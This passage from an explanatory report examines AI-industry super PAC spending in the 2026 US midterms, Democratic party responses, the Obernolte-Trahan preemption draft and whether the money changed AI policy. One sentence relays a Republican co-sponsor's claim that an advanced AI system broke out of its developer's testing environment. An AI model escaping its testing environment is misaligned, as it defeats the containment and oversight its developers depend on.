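Unions have spoken publicly about preemption, but none is known to have issued a statement on Leading the Future. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google's parent company, was among more than 140 organisations that asked House leaders in 2025 to reject a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. Unions also signed a second letter, to Senate leaders, that objected to the Senate tying the ban to billions of dollars for broadband (Demand Progress' *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version*). Both letters concerned bills that Congress considered before Leading the Future launched.

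Two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, went further by helping fund Guardrails Alliance PAC, which campaigned against candidates LTF had backed. Their opposition to the network does not commit other unions to the same position. For example, the public employees' union AFSCME endorsed Casar's bill on AI and jobs, but that does not amount to endorsing his appeal to refuse AI industry money.

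### What the party did

The Democratic National Committee (DNC) took up outside spending at its April meeting in New Orleans. Zayed Kadir, a member from New York, had submitted a resolution that was partly about AI, included in the DNC's *Proposed Resolutions for the Resolutions Committee on April 9, 2026* (2026). In the preamble, Kadir and the co-sponsors complained that AI and crypto committees had misled primary voters with ads on unrelated issues. They also warned that both industries had a financial interest in shaping regulation, labour protections and privacy law.

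The clauses setting out what the DNC would do did not mention AI. They condemned "unregulated dark money" in primaries, encouraged candidates to state their positions on issues that attracted outside spending, and urged them to "be vigilant" about the source and intent of that spending. A candidate could follow this advice and still welcome an endorsement from LTF.

The term "dark money" also didn't fit Think Big well, because its donors are public. The preamble used the term for unlimited corporate money as well as undisclosed donations, but in its usual sense it applies only to the network's nonprofit.

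The resolutions committee approved a broad condemnation of dark money and then rejected a separate resolution that named AIPAC. Ken Martin, the DNC's chair, defended the outcome as "a blanket repudiation" and said members had chosen it over addressing each industry or lobby separately. Andrew Lachman, a DNC member quoted in *DNC votes down 'dark money' resolution singling out AIPAC* (Doshi, 2026), argued that naming a single group made the resolution look as if it was "about something else" than campaign finance. Allison Minnerly, the resolution's sponsor, replied that AIPAC had not hesitated to single out progressives.

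Martin's approach spared the party a separate fight over each donor, including the one over AIPAC, which members clearly most wanted to avoid. But it also let the DNC avoid deciding whether Democrats should accept help from the AI industry. Larry Cohen, co-chair of the progressive group Our Revolution, wanted the party to "do something on this issue, not just say something".

In May, Senators Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley, Tina Smith, Peter Welch and Chris Van Hollen wrote to Martin and to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, with a more definite proposal. They called the April resolution an "important first step" and named AI, crypto and AIPAC as the main concerns, Common Dreams (2026) reported. They argued that national and state parties should require every Democratic candidate to sign a pledge opposing super PAC spending by billionaires and corporations on the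 candidate's behalf in primaries. Party bodies could enforce the pledge by withholding endorsements, among other penalties.

The senators also wrote that the AI industry had "already spent over $185 million this year alone". They seem to have confused money raised with money spent. Campaign Legal Center later counted just over $180 million in donations to AI groups for the midterms, while the two main networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries.

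In August, Sanders wrote again, this time also addressing Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. He asked for a complete ban and said the party already had "the power to prohibit super PACs from participating in its primaries", according to Common Dreams. Jaime Harrison, Martin's predecessor, had objected in 2025 that party rules cannot bind super PACs. His objection is hard to rebut, because independent groups can buy ads whatever the DNC decides.

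The May proposal mostly avoids this problem by regulating candidates. But the party would have to punish candidates only for failing to oppose the spending, because if it punished them for the spending itself, a super PAC could damage a candidate it disliked by running an ad supporting them. According to Common Dreams, the DNC had taken no concrete action by August, and Warren complained that there had been no meaningful change.

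Neither Jeffries nor the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's House campaign arm, is known to have taken a position on LTF's money. Jeffries and fellow House Democratic leaders Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar did not respond when NOTUS asked about corporate PAC money, a related but different subject. Common Dreams noted that Jeffries and Schumer had long histories of AIPAC support and had embraced crypto after the industry's 2024 spending.

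Jeffries had already faced criticism over the industry's influence. In January, the Revolving Door Project (2026) and other advocacy groups objected to the leaders he chose for a new House Democratic commission on AI, saying the party should not rely on members with records of "deferring to Big Tech". The co-chairs included Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Within a few months, LTF had endorsed Gottheimer, and Public First's Democratic super PAC had spent heavily to help Foushee.

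### Foushee and the Anthropic question

Foushee, a congresswoman from North Carolina, won her primary against Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner whom Justice Democrats supported. In the final week, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more than $1.6 million on Foushee's behalf. Andrabi complained that the ads presented her as a fighter against Trump and his immigration agency and never mentioned AI, even though the candidates disagreed about it. Allam wanted a federal ban on new AI data centres, which Foushee did not support.

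Andrabi called this "pay-to-play politics" and argued that there was no good side in a contest between AI companies. Ocasio-Cortez's phrase "AI money" would also cover both networks, and Campaign Legal Center puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's political money in the same category. The Bleeding the Future pledge, however, applies only to LTF. QuitGPT says this is because LTF is the largest AI super PAC and "the worst of the worst". QuitGPT began with a boycott of ChatGPT, so it also had an obvious reason to start with a fund that OpenAI's president helped finance.

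Voters of Tomorrow, a youth organisation in the coalition, warned on the pledge's site against "proxy wars between AI companies", then concluded that "we must defeat OpenAI and Palantir's SuperPAC".

Public First generally responds to such criticism by saying that it exists to counter LTF and wants tighter regulation. Andrabi oversimplifies in calling Jobs and Democracy PAC "Anthropic's super PAC", because Anthropic barred the use of its gifts in elections. But a large restricted gift can pay for a nonprofit's other work and free up more of its remaining money for campaigns.

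Foushee's later record does not fit Andrabi's account very well. In August, she joined Casar in introducing a bill to tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs for workers they displace. The bill makes it hard to describe her as someone the industry paid to leave it alone, though the ads may still have influenced her, since Public First also favours regulation.

Disclosure is a stronger reason to include Public First. Jobs and Democracy PAC has received millions from Public First Action, whose donors can stay anonymous. The DNC's resolution applies more clearly to that funding than to Think Big's if "dark money" has its ordinary meaning. Yet the Bleeding the Future pledge allows candidates who sign it to welcome Jobs and Democracy PAC's ads.

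## Whether the money changed Democratic AI policy

A political fund can shape policy by helping to elect people who already agree with it (selection), moving the politicians it supports towards its position (persuasion), or scaring others out of opposing it (deterrence). Evidence of selection would be wins by like-minded candidates who would probably have lost without the fund's help. Evidence of persuasion would be a politician changing position after receiving support, with no better explanation for the change. Deterrence is the hardest to detect, because it consists of legislators and candidates not writing bills or giving speeches that they otherwise would have.

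Preemption is the best issue on which to look for these effects, since a national framework was the network's central demand. Support for AI regulation in general is much weaker evidence, because a Democrat could vote for many AI rules without disappointing LTF. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto said that LTF even supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act. The network had opposed Bores largely because he wanted a tougher version.

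### Who won with the network's help

CNBC found that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed across both parties had won their primaries. Two had yet to face voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. But most of the Democrats it backed were sitting House members, who seldom lose primaries, and helping incumbents such as Yvette Clarke or Josh Gottheimer keep their seats does not give the industry a new vote.

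The money could have had more effect on who was elected in the races that Melissa Bean and Ben McAdams won. But both had other advantages, and neither was in Congress in 2026 to vote on preemption.

Campaign Legal Center argues that super PAC spending can also determine who is able to mount a viable campaign. A count of wins and losses would not include anyone who decided not to run because of the size of the fund.

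### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under its main bargain, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but could still regulate how people use and deploy them. The federal government would take over regulation of the areas covered by safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, including New York's RAISE Act.

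In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors to check their compliance twice a year. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, potentially far more than New York's. But developers would have 15 days to report most serious incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York.

Trahan and Obernolte wrote in a joint op-ed that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines" and that lasting policy needed both parties (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Trahan said the draft changed state power without removing it, since states would still police discrimination, deception and consumer harm (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also welcomed the draft with reservations. Maldonado called it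 one of the most serious federal attempts at a national framework (*The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, 2026).

The opposition was much larger. In a June 18 letter, Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups, including the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), asked congressional leaders to reject the bill. They argued that only the states were protecting the public from AI and that states had deliberately made their laws compatible. They wrote that the draft would freeze that work "over the fear of a patchwork that has not materialized" (quoted in Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, also wrote to Congress against the preemption clause.

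Demand Progress exaggerated when it called the draft a federal ban on state regulation of AI, because the text did not block laws on use and deployment. The objection to the timing is harder to answer, because three years is a long time to stop states from regulating how companies build a technology that changes this quickly. Some of the industry also disliked the bargain. NetChoice, a trade group that generally supported the effort, complained to Roll Call about an "aggressive auditing regime".

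### What the supported Democrats did

The Democrats LTF endorsed did not all back the draft. Suhas Subramanyam, whom the network had endorsed by mid-April, joined Trahan in releasing it. Gottheimer, whom it had also endorsed by then, co-led the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which declined to support the draft the same day. In its *STATEMENT* (2026), the commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The statement did not mention preemption, so it does not prove that Gottheimer objected to overriding state laws, but it does make him a poor example of a politician who did what his backers wanted.

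The timing of Subramanyam's case fits persuasion, but selection explains the case at least as well, since LTF may have endorsed him because he was already open to a federal standard. In July he also co-sponsored a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, which would set a single national standard for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk. He called it "not perfect" and "only the first step", as quoted in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He described the situation as "a four-alarm fire" in a week when, according to a Republican co-sponsor, an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. An incident like that could influence a legislator regardless of super PAC support.

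Trahan's record suggests that Democrats could reach a similar position without the network. She is not known to have had its endorsement. In May, the Tech Oversight Project urged a Massachusetts member of Congress, apparently Trahan, to resist a deal with Obernolte. Its *Final No AI Preemption Letter* (2026) credited the recipient with helping to defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. If the letter was to her, she had opposed a ban that offered little in return and later accepted a shorter one in exchange for federal rules. Representative Ted Lieu made the same distinction when he told CNBC that both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing".

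None of the others is known to have clearly changed position. Sam Liccardo was discussing a preemptive standard before LTF existed. Val Hoyle spoke more warmly of the network after it endorsed her, but she is not known to have withdrawn her criticism of the White House plan to override state laws. Clarke had already proposed rules for AI systems used in housing, employment and credit, as Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026) noted, and LTF endorsed her anyway.

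These are only a handful of members over a few months, and there is no floor vote on either bill to compare. Even if a member clearly changed position, lobbying would make it hard to attribute the change to election spending. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to an NPR report, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). That is more than LTF's network spent on the elections. A member who came to support preemption might have been persuaded by those lobbyists or by local employers, so a vote for it after an ad campaign would not show that the ads were the cause.

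### Were other Democrats afraid?

In September, Common Dreams' "F*ck the Consultants" (2026) quoted a complaint that candidates were "avoiding an enormously consequential issue" because they feared attack ads from AI super PACs. Such avoidance is consistent with deterrence, but candidates also avoid subjects on which they have no settled view, or which their pollsters rank below the cost of living. Showing that fear was the reason would require examples of named candidates who had planned to campaign on AI and then dropped it.

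Molly White, who runs the election-spending tracker Tech Influence Watch, told NPR that a major purpose of the spending on the Bores race was "sending a message to other candidates", since one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She expected whichever network won to use its victory as a threat, so her concern also applies to Public First.

The message to other legislators was not very clear, however. Micah Lasher had backed the same safety law, and LTF spent nothing against him. Another legislator might conclude that voting for such a law was safe but being its lead author was risky. That could still help the industry, since a safety bill needs a legislator willing to write it. Before the primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto industry's playbook did not work for AI.

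Many Democrats kept proposing strict measures. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called for a moratorium on data centres. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took up the cause at a congressional hearing, where she held up jars of brown water from a Georgia county that has a Meta data centre, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*. Elizabeth Warren proposed taxing AI companies and data centres. Greg Casar's August bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax large AI companies.

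In September, Sanders and Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). None of these proposals has become law.

Sanders, Warren and Ocasio-Cortez are nationally known and raise money easily, so they are among the politicians least likely to be frightened by an attack ad. Their bills show that the network did not silence the party, but they are little evidence of how a first-time candidate in a close primary would respond. Illinois is somewhat better evidence. Think Big spent about $2.6 million on two House candidates there, and Governor JB Pritzker was preparing to sign a major AI safety bill after LTF had begun its campaign against Bores.

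### The autumn retreat

The AI super PACs sharply reduced their spending after the primaries. Axios had written in July that the biggest AI spending might still be ahead, and Leading the Future had $31 million ready for the midterms.

Sledge combined FEC records with independent ratings of how competitive each race was, and found that only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. The figure can mislead because the total seems to include the networks' primary spending, so the share would have been fairly low even if they had spent heavily in the autumn.

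LTF had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's findings. About $2.3 million of that, or 31 percent, had gone to races that one analytics site rated as competitive, and all of it was for one Republican, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina.

LTF had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham by election day, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". That was nearly half of the roughly $10 million that LTF spent on the general election, according to Stan. Andrews clearly thought the industry was a useful target. But Democrats did well across the country that night, and it's impossible to tell from one result how many votes the nickname won her.

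The network was also losing donors, according to Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026), a repost that does not identify where the article first appeared. In it, an anonymous Democratic fundraiser from Silicon Valley said LTF's leaders were "trying to hide right now". A spokesman for Public First told The Intercept much the same, but he had an interest in making his rival look weak. The best-documented loss is the second $25 million that Greg and Anna Brockman did not give.

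LTF's network had a small autumn budget, but not because it was short of money. It reported $34 million in cash in October and finished the election with just over $20 million, so it could have spent two or three times as much. The unspent money may still have some deterrent effect, since LTF can use it in 2028.

### Why the network pulled back

Democrats' refusal of the money was probably not the main cause of the retreat, although progressives could claim it as a success for their campaign to make Democrats refuse. If refusal had been the main cause, LTF should have had trouble finding Democrats to support, or have turned towards Republicans. None of the Democrats it backed is known to have disavowed it, and it endorsed four more Democrats in September. Its biggest autumn failure was in a Republican's race, where a Democratic pledge did not apply.

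Public anger over data centres and jobs is a better explanation for how little the network spent. Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against LTF, commissioned that poll, so the number deserves some caution, but it would still make a campaign consultant hesitate.

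Public First complicates this account because it wants tighter regulation, which voters say they want too, yet it had spent only $1.1 million on general election races by October 26. Voters may dislike AI money whatever its purpose, or both networks may have concluded that their money has more effect in primaries.

LTF preferred safe seats well before the autumn. Its high win rate in the primaries came largely from backing candidates who were likely to win anyway, and a group that wants friends in both parties has reason to stay out of the races that decide which party controls Congress. This preference explains where the money went, but it explains less well why $20 million was left over, especially since Fairshake, the group LTF was modeled on, had been willing to oppose a sitting senator in a close general election.

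The most likely explanation is therefore that an existing preference for safe seats grew stronger as the industry became less popular. The refusal campaign probably mattered more for helping to convey that unpopularity to politicians than on its own. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

### The party's agenda for 2028

Democrats came out of the midterms more confident about AI but without an agreed policy. In June, Lieu said the House commission would give Hakeem Jeffries a framework by the end of the year, for use if the party won the House, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Axios expected such a plan to concede less to the industry on preemption than Trahan's had. Any bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, so it would probably need some Republican support.

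On November 13, a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together announced a research effort, starting at $1.1 million, on how the party should address voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential election. The group had spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation. The announcement came as Democrats met in Denver, where party data analyst David Shor told the audience they were watching "the birth of a new political issue", according to *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

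Rob Flaherty, one of the group's founders, said voters had not known which party to trust on AI at the start of the election cycle, but that Democrats now had the lead because of Trump. "Regulating technology is where the voters are," he said. LTF also says it wants regulation, so a party that campaigns for guardrails will still have to decide whether to let states write their own.
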